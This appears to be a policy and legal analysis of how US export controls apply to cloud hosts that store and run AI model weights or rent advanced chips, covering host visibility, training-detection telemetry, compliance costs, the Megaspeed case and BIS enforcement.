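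The objection would be stronger if BIS accepted confidential computing as end-to-end encryption, because a host could then run a stolen model for years without seeing it, and nobody would have exported it to the host's data center. If BIS refused, though, developers would lose a legal reason to use the best available protection against a dishonest host. BIS could avoid that choice by extending the exclusion to running a model only if the host has verified the customer's identity, which does not require opening the file.

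## What a host can learn without inspecting the weights

A host learns a good deal about its customers without opening their files, because it keeps records to bill them, run its machines and catch fraud. These records matter legally because whether a host has "knowledge" under the EAR depends partly on the facts it has.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that hosts help oversee AI development by checking the identity of any customer whose total computing passed a threshold and reporting those that matched a high-risk profile. Hosts bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), which can be converted into an approximate number of operations, so a host could apply the threshold without access to the customer's data. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out which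 facts about a customer's work a host could check. They interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of large and small providers to find out what hosts already record.

An export investigator would want to know whether a customer is doing a large training run, which model the customer is training or running, and who will receive the weights. A host's records give a good estimate of a run's size and partial evidence of who will receive the weights, but almost no information about which model is involved.

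### What hosts record

Account records include the customer's name, email address, phone number, and bank or card details. They also include the IP address, time zone, device and language of the people who log in. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this information.

Billing records are harder to fake because the host creates them. They show which chips the customer rented, how many, and for how long. Hosts also measure the data entering and leaving their networks, sometimes to charge for it, and track power use and traffic between machines to keep the service running. Governments are starting to ask for some of these figures. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

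Each AI chip also reports readings such as how busy it is and how much memory it is using, but only some hosts receive them. On many rented machines, the software that collects them runs in the customer's part of the machine, so the host gets them only if the customer agrees.

Even when a customer encrypts its files and uses confidential computing, the host knows who is paying, how many chips are running, how much power they draw and how much data leaves the building. Encryption hides the files' contents, and confidential computing also hides the model while it runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips this protection extends to the links between chips. The H100's confidential mode also turns off the chip's detailed performance counters, to prevent anyone from using them to infer the data.

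| What the host might see | Customer encrypts its files | Customer also uses confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, payment and logins | Visible | Visible |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Visible | Visible |
| Amount and destination of outgoing data | Visible | Visible |
| Power use | Visible | Visible |
| The chip's own activity readings | Visible on some services | Mostly hidden |
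| Weights and users' questions while the model runs | Readable in memory | Hidden |

### How many chips a large training run needs

The January 2025 rule's threshold of 10^26 operations is still a useful benchmark for a very large run.

An Nvidia H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips seldom reach their top speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another, so Heim and colleagues assumed that they average 34 percent of it. On that assumption:

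- One chip performs about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.2 × 10^18 an hour.
- A run of 10^26 operations takes about 82 million chip-hours.
- Finishing the run in 90 days takes about 38,000 chips.

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost more than $160 million, and the chips alone would draw up to 27 megawatts. Ten thousand H100s would take about eleven months to finish it. Heim and colleagues estimate that it would need more computing time, about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies a top speed of only about 6 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. Newer chips need fewer hours. The B200's top speed is about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, so at the same utilization the run would take about 36 million chip-hours, or 17,000 chips for 90 days.

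A host would almost certainly notice an order large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. The chips exchange results constantly during training, so the customer needs them close together on a very fast network, which the host has to reserve or build. The two companies would also negotiate a contract first. Even if the customer encrypted everything it uploaded, the host would know that it had sold enough computing power for such a run.

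A host that knows only how many chip-hours a customer used cannot tell whether the customer trained one large model, because chip-hours set only an upper limit on the amount of computation. The customer could have used the same chips to train fifty smaller models or to answer questions for millions of people. Measuring how hard the chips are working gives a better estimate. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes how to do this across all of a company's chips by combining each chip's clock speed with a counter that records how often its main arithmetic units are busy. The method requires no changes to customers' software, but it doesn't work where the counter is off or the host cannot read it.

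Even an accurate count of operations can differ from what an honest customer declares. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a customer might report a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A host that found this gap should ask about it but not treat it as proof of a false declaration.

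Section 744.24 avoids the problem, because its threshold depends on the chips' rated power and not on how many operations the customer performs.

The amount of compute a customer uses is a poor way to identify smaller AI projects. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, equivalent to about 1,300 chips running for 90 days. A customer using that much would be valuable to a large cloud company but would not stand out.

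### Telling training from other work

Training and inference (running a finished model) use a chip differently. In inference, the chip passes text through the model. In training, it also works backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) estimates that training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results. Exchanging results takes less power, so the power use of the whole cluster rises and falls about once a second.

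Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that hosts could probably recognize large training runs from patterns like these. They cited earlier research in which a program identified which of ten types of AI model a job involved with 95 percent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs. But they doubted the result would carry over to commercial data centers, where software and hardware vary more. They also warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

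Three studies from 2026 tested ways to learn about language-model workloads without inspecting the weights. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables, so they did not have to trust the chip's own readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on the power supply of an entire data center would be enough to detect training.

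| Study | Measurement | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, with at most eight chips at a time | 98.2 percent accuracy at telling training from everything else |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables, ten million times a second | 930 five-second recordings of one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97 percent accuracy at telling training, inference and non-AI work apart |
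| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a data center, at least twice a second | Simulated data, in five-minute stretches | At least 96 percent of undisguised training runs detected, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate |

Rahman and Tajdari's method is the most practical for a host that can get the readings, because it needs no new equipment. It also worked on chip types missing from the program's training data, as long as that data covered several others. Its weakness is that the program mistook about 3 percent of other work for training, though this mattered little in the study because 867 of the 1,404 runs were training.

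Suppose a host checks 10,000 jobs and only 100 are training. If the program's error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 99 of the 100 but would also flag about 300 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four alerts would be wrong. The host could avoid most of the false alerts by checking only large rentals, which it can identify from its billing records.

Kimpson and colleagues tested a rule with a 1 percent false-alarm rate for every five minutes, which comes to about three false alarms a day at a data center that never trains anything. They also tested a rule that judges a whole day of readings together, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In their simulation, however, one job accounted for 90 percent of the AI computing load, so training would be harder to detect at a host with hundreds of small customers behind one meter. The meter detects a regular rhythm, and other work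 with a similar rhythm can set it off.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured real hardware, but only one chip, running models with 4 to 21 billion weights. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip briefly draws less power. None of the three studies measured a cluster of thousands of chips, where a host would most want to detect training. All three groups found that detection can become less reliable when somebody tries to disguise training.

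A host can rely on its own power meters to monitor its customers, but a government monitoring the host cannot rely on those meters, because the host could alter the readings. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that regulators would need chips that protect and sign their own readings. An inspector could instead install a probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's, but would need access to the building and a way to prevent tampering with the probe.

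Telling training from inference matters less in export law now that BIS no longer controls weights by training size, because section 744.24 covers both. The section exempts recommender systems, but none of the three studies tested whether measurements could distinguish these from language models. The line between training and inference may also blur, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many answers and then learns from their scores, so part of the training is inference.

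### Which model the customer is running

Heim and colleagues concluded that a host largely cannot confirm which model or dataset a customer is using without looking at the customer's code or data. The number of chips rented gives a rough idea of the model's size. A customer that rents 25 H100s to run one model may be running one with about a trillion weights. But companies have published models of that size for anyone to download. If the engineer in Shanghai rents 25 H100s to run a stolen model, his bill, power use and traffic will look much like those of a customer running a published one.

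Physical measurements might reveal a little more. Rahman and Tajdari mention earlier work in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cables. But two companies can train the same structure on different data and get different models, so the structure alone doesn't identify the model. A host that took such measurements would also be extracting trade secrets that its customers pay it to protect.

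The host therefore needs outside information to identify a model, such as a developer's report that its stolen weights went to a particular server. The host can then check its records to see whether the customer using that server received a file of the right size, on the right date, from the address the developer named.

### Who will receive the weights

Weights are large enough that transferring them shows up in traffic records. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, puts a frontier model's weights at hundreds of gigabytes or more. Some researchers have therefore proposed monitoring or limiting the data that leaves a server, and Anthropic includes such limits in its security measures.

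Copying a model's weights off a server that normally sends only text would stand out because of the size of the transfer. A thousand-word answer takes up about six kilobytes, so the server would have to send more than 300 million of them to match one copy of a two-terabyte model. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, that copy can leave in under half an hour.

But customers also move terabytes of video, backups and training data, and encryption keeps the host from telling these files from weights. The host sees only where the data goes first. If a customer in Frankfurt sends its weights to Singapore, the host has no record of a copy that somebody there later sends to Shanghai.

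Egan and Heim's warning signs include large flows of data to or from a country of concern, logins from there, owners or directors with strong ties to such a country, and unexplained funding. A host can check ownership and funding before it rents out chips, but it may notice a large transfer only after the weights have been transferred.

A host can also ask the customer what it plans to do. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts ask this about any order large enough to train a frontier model, compare the answer with automated measurements and follow up doubtful cases. For example, months of steady training on a customer's chips would cast doubt on its claim to be running a chatbot. But a host cannot use measurements to check a promise about where the weights will go afterward, and Egan and Heim accepted that customers' stated plans are hard to verify.

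### Proving a fact without revealing the work

The attestation used in confidential computing already gives a customer a limited way to prove a fact about its work while keeping the rest secret. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the report from Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, as showing that the chip is genuine and running in confidential mode. Neither that report nor the processor's report on the software it started shows what the model can do or who will receive it.

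To prove more, the customer would have to run a program that both it and the host trust. If a developer reports a theft and gives the host a digital fingerprint of the stolen file, the suspected customer could run a published program inside its protected machine that fingerprints its own weights and reports only whether the fingerprints match. The hardware would attest that the program was the published one. A match would be very strong evidence of theft, but a mismatch would prove little, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

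Some of the technology for this exists. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a fast way to check, on the AI chips themselves, that a machine has loaded the expected model. The version that uses hardware to authenticate the result depended on a newer Intel technology called TDX Connect.

A customer might instead want to prove that it is only answering questions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a method in which a checker re-runs a random sample of the declared work and compares the results exactly. For a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes users' questions to many companies' models, the paper estimates that re-running 50 batches a day would take about a hundred-thousandth of the service's computing, or roughly three server processors. The most pessimistic estimate is about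 275 processors. The checker needs the same weights and questions, so the customer would have to trust somebody with both or let a protected machine do the checking.

Proving how much computation went into a model would take new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each AI chip a secure processor that issues a "receipt" with every intermediate result. The receipt would record how many operations went into that result and could include fingerprints of the training data. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers training started from, would give the total for the finished model. A customer that had rented enough chips for a very large run could then prove that its model had used far less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this design as at an early stage.

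All of these methods depend on the customer's cooperation. An honest developer with a large contract might well agree, since it could answer the host's questions without handing over its model, but a thief would refuse. The host could make proof a condition of renting, but to catch someone running stolen weights on 30 chips, it would have to demand proof from every customer renting that few chips.

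## Whether duties on hosts work: costs, displacement and other intermediaries

A host usually knows who its customers are and how many chips they rent, even when it cannot read their files. The case for legally requiring it to act on that information is weaker if someone else could prevent the same harm at lower cost, or if the customers it turns away find another host.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

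The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Judges use a similar comparison to decide whether someone was careless. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is at fault for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability.

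For hosted models and the chips that run them, the cheapest preventer depends on the harm.

| What the government wants to prevent | Who can prevent it most cheaply | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A partner passes on the developer's weights | The developer, which chooses its partners and can sell access instead of copies | It cannot get a copy back |
| A thief copies weights from a rented server | The developer for keys and passwords, the host for its building and administrators | Neither can easily check the other's work |
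| A thief runs his copy on rented chips | The host he rents from | His order is small, and he can try other hosts |
| A Chinese company trains a model on chips it rents abroad | The host, which signs the contract | The host wants the rent |
| A host sends its chips to China | The chip seller | It may lose track of the chips after delivery |

An honest customer could prevent violations at a lower cost than any of these intermediaries because it already knows what it will do with the weights or chips, but most of these cases involve a dishonest customer.

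Suppose hosts open 50,000 accounts a year that are large enough to run a frontier model, and checking each customer costs $100, for a total of $5 million a year. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance each year that someone will run a stolen model on rented chips and do $2 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $20 million. If the checks stop half of these attempts, they save $10 million. But if half of the people turned away then find a host that doesn't check, the saving falls to $5 million and the checks only break even. These figures are hypothetical, and I know of no real ones, but they show that displacement can matter as much as cost.

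Calabresi's test also does little to address whether the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost would rather keep the business. Reinier Kraakman, another law professor, wrote in 1986 about "gatekeepers", companies that can block wrongdoing by refusing to serve the wrongdoer. He argued that penalizing them works only if they can stop the wrongdoer whatever his alternatives are, and if the law can get them to look for wrongdoing at a reasonable cost. Hosts do badly on the first condition because a refused customer can go elsewhere, but better on the second because they already collect most of the information they would have to check.

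### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

Much of the industry's evidence on cost consists of predictions about a rule that BIS never enforced. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip makers, objected to the AI Diffusion Rule's monitoring and recordkeeping requirements and to its cap of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100 chips) on most countries. One large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance, leaving nothing for local competitors. The association thought that BIS's approval program for trusted data centers would also concentrate the market in a few large providers.

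Chip makers stood to lose sales under that rule, so their forecast deserves some skepticism. But the point about concentration is plausible for any duty on hosts, because much of the cost is fixed. Employing five people to check customers' ownership might cost $1 million a year, which is a tenth of the revenue of a host that takes in $10 million but a negligible share of Amazon's. Large American providers also benefit from the November 2026 rule's license exemption for chips they receive in Malaysia and four other countries.

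In *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data center operators to need information about their customers' customers, which their existing contracts may not entitle them to. A host that can't get this information may have to suspend a customer, and the firm advises companies to estimate the revenue they could lose.

The costs may also reach data centers that rent out no computing power and only provide space, electricity and cooling for servers their tenants own. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) warned these data centers that they could be liable if restricted chips or sanctioned users turned up in their buildings, even through a tenant's own tenants. Such a landlord is unlikely to be the party that can prevent violations at the lowest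 cost. It knows who pays the rent and how much electricity the servers use, but it has no login records and no contract with the people using the chips.

Small hosts also get less help from the government than they used to. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that penalties are rising while official training and outreach have slowed. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026), published a week before the November rule, made a similar point about Commerce and proposed four steps to keep the burden on companies manageable. Large hosts can hire lawyers to make up for the missing guidance.

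### Where the customers go

The best evidence of displacement is the building boom in Southeast Asia, which National Law Review links to the chip controls on China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" around the controls.

It is harder to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies have rented, because most public figures cover single companies or deals. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* notes that iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast transcript from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three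 gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that ByteDance and other Chinese companies accounted for a lot of the new capacity.

Smuggling is a separate route to advanced chips. According to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, the research group Epoch estimated that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That range is too wide to support a precise claim about how well the controls work.

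Industry groups usually warn that duties on American hosts will push customers to foreign ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed to Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud businesses, which were expanding abroad. This was a strong objection to the 2024 customer identification proposal, which applied only to American providers. It is weaker against the November rule, which also applies to a Malaysian or German host that uses advanced American chips. A Chinese company that wants to avoid that rule can still use Chinese chips, rent a little computing power from each of several unrelated hosts, or rent in the United States.

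Chinese demand for computing power could also return to smuggled chips. National Law Review asks why anyone would divert chips to China when, as far as companies could tell, they could lawfully sell the computing power there. Requiring a license for large rentals removes that reason not to smuggle. The requirement may still be worthwhile, since smuggled chips are expensive and come without the manufacturer's support, but a drop in rentals would overstate its effect if some customers switched to smuggled chips.

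Chip sellers have begun to set their own limits. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centers in November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. If Nvidia measures business in chips, a data center with 20,000 H100s could rent 9,800 of them to Chinese customers, about 13 times what section 744.24 allows without a license. Nvidia's limit seems better suited to the older control on chips sold "for" a Chinese company, which BIS now says applied when the company used more than half of a data center.

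### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, sells Chinese companies computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press article *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). US officials suspect that the company also diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and the following month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted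 its agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

The case became a scandal on 29 October 2026, when the *Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List.

None of this is a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. BIS can list a company because of a risk, and it cited a significant risk of diversion. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but has not charged the company. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* reports that Singapore is examining whether Megaspeed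 broke local law.

Bloomberg found in trade records that Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, and NextShark reports that it rented much of this to Alibaba. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions $12 billion in deals that Alice Huang reportedly helped to arrange. CBS News cites an estimate, from sources close to her, that at least $7.5 billion of chips ended up with Chinese companies through firms linked to her. None of these figures is a total for chips that physically went to China. Most lawyers also thought at the time that renting chips in Malaysia to Alibaba was legal, although on BIS's current reading Nvidia would have needed a license if it knew that Alibaba would use more than half of a data center.

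One of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* cites a *Financial Times* report that Apex lent money through a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, which pledged its business as collateral. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. A loan from a large customer makes it harder to treat the host as an independent check on that customer, though it isn't evidence of smuggling.

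The main difficulty the affair raises for duties on hosts is that the host is itself the suspect, and a host that wants a forbidden customer will not screen him out. The duty then has to fall on the chip seller. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asking whether Nvidia had known its client. Nvidia has since set up an export control committee and, according to Lau and colleagues, will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. These checks should catch chips that leave for China, but they can't show who is renting chips that stay in place.

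Analysts disagree about how much the listing of Megaspeed will do. In Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, argues that it will have essentially no effect on the company's access to Nvidia's processors. A factory in Taiwan makes most of them, and Commerce left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. According to the article, however, advanced chips already fall under a separate worldwide rule, so Megaspeed needs a license for them anyway, and BIS will now presume that it should refuse one. The article seems right about the most advanced chips, but slower ones may still get through.

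### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

BIS is a small agency for the work the November rule requires. It has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState that relayed a report in *The Atlantic*. BIS has asked Congress for 290 more. According to the same report, Commerce had moved three or four agents at a time to Secretary Lutnick's personal security detail. Commerce acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against him.

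Former officials, speaking anonymously, told CBS News that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, and that their directors took no action. Commerce did not answer CBS's questions. But public records support one of the officials' complaints. Before the Megaspeed listing, BIS had last added a company to the Entity List on 9 October 2025, and the bureau had not gone a full year without an addition since 2008. Commerce's inspector general began a review of the bureau's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November.

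Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. However, the Cadence case alone accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties BIS imposed in fiscal 2025. BIS made 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries that year, an average of 25 per country across all products. An inspector who visits a data center can count the chips, but has to read contracts and login records to find out who uses them.

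A fine deters a host only if the host is likely enough to get caught. A host that rents 800 H100s to a Shanghai company for a year, at an assumed $2 an hour each, takes in about $14 million. If $4 million of that is profit and the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction, or $28 million, breaking the rule is profitable on average unless the chance of the full fine is at least one in seven. The threat of losing future chip supplies lowers that threshold considerably for a host that wants to expand.

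Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the rule the most significant expansion of these controls under the Trump administration, but says it leaves open important questions about which existing rentals qualify for the 90-day transition. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. If the bureau's staff did little of the drafting this time, hosts may wait longer for answers about what the rule means. Some members of Congress evidently want stricter controls. Lau and colleagues report that a revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

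### Other businesses that cannot look inside

American banks generally have 30 days to report a suspicious payment of $5,000 or more. The law protects them from lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to warn the customer, but neither rule applies to hosts that report to Commerce. A bank also sees the payment, sender and recipient that investigators care about, whereas a host sees only signs of what a customer is doing with its chips. Banks elsewhere follow broadly similar rules because the Financial Action Task Force, an international body, sets common standards and publicly names countries that fall short. A client that one bank refuses will probably face the same questions at the next. Hosts have no equivalent standards, so a strict host mostly protects itself rather than stopping the customers it refuses from using another host.

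Even banking rules often fail. TD Bank, for example, pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years.

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a web host does not owe damages for a user's pirated film if it did not know about the film and removes it promptly after a notice from the owner. The host does not have to search for infringing files, though it must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. A similar safe harbor would suit a host that stores encrypted weights, because it would not have to inspect anything until a developer wrote to it. But the host could not open the weights to check the developer's claim, as it can with a film. The copyright law also requires the host to restore a file within 14 business days if the user objects and the owner does not sue, which would be a bad default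 for a stolen frontier model.

**Social media companies.** In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the terrorist group ISIS by letting it use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew that ISIS had accounts, but they had treated it like any other user and had no special connection to the attack. A host that stores one file among millions could make much the same argument. But the Court left room for liability where a company sells something so dangerous that supplying a terrorist group amounts to helping it, citing a 1943 case about a firm that sold a doctor huge quantities of morphine by mail. Supplying a thousand advanced chips is closer to those morphine sales than providing a Twitter account is.

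**Internet providers.** In 2019 a jury awarded Sony and other record companies $1 billion in their suit against Cox, which had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). It held that an internet provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, which it shows by encouraging them or offering a service tailored to infringement. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that the reasoning left the 1998 safe harbor with little purpose, since few providers would now need it.

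Hosts will cite both rulings, but neither protects them from BIS. The Court was interpreting copyright law and a terrorism statute, while the EAR separately ban storing an item with knowledge of a violation. A host that ignored a credible letter about stolen weights might avoid copyright liability under *Cox* and still owe BIS a penalty. The rulings may help hosts more against the vaguer charge that they "permitted" a violation, because a court could find the reasoning about passive services persuasive.

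The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can penalize a company that did not know it was serving a forbidden customer. In 2020 Amazon paid about $134,000 over orders for people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, among others. Its screening software had missed an address spelled "Krimea". OFAC could have asked for more than $1 billion, but it took into account that Amazon had reported the violations itself and that they were not egregious. Liability without fault is tolerable when regulators show that kind of restraint and the company has a published list to check names against. Hosts can check customers' names in the same way, but no list of stolen weights exists, and encrypting the file would defeat one anyway. Sanctions also lead some companies to refuse customers from whole countries to be safe. A host with strict liability for weights might refuse every small company from Singapore, including legitimate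 ones.

### When a warning comes too late

The best argument against waiting for a notice is that nobody can undo a theft of weights. Copyright law can tolerate some delay because the damage from copying a song builds up gradually with each copy. Most of the damage from a stolen frontier model may come from the first copy that reaches a hostile intelligence service. AWS took about four hours to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, which is quick for a large company, but a thief can copy a two-terabyte model in under half an hour. Delay is a similar problem with chips. Commerce listed Megaspeed two years after it began investigating, long after the company had received its equipment.

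This argument supports duties that apply before anything goes wrong, though it matters which host they fall on. Checking the identity of everyone who rents 30 chips does not prevent theft, because a thief who rents chips to run the weights has already stolen them. The host that stored the developer's own copy could have prevented the theft by limiting how much data leaves the server, vetting its administrators and alerting the developer to an unusually large transfer. A legal duty to take these steps would add most where the developer's contract demands too little of the host.

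A late notice still has some value, because a stolen model needs chips to run. Closing the thief's account stops him until he finds another host, and his copy loses some of its value as newer models come out. Closing accounts helps much more against a criminal who depends on rented chips than against a government with its own data centers.
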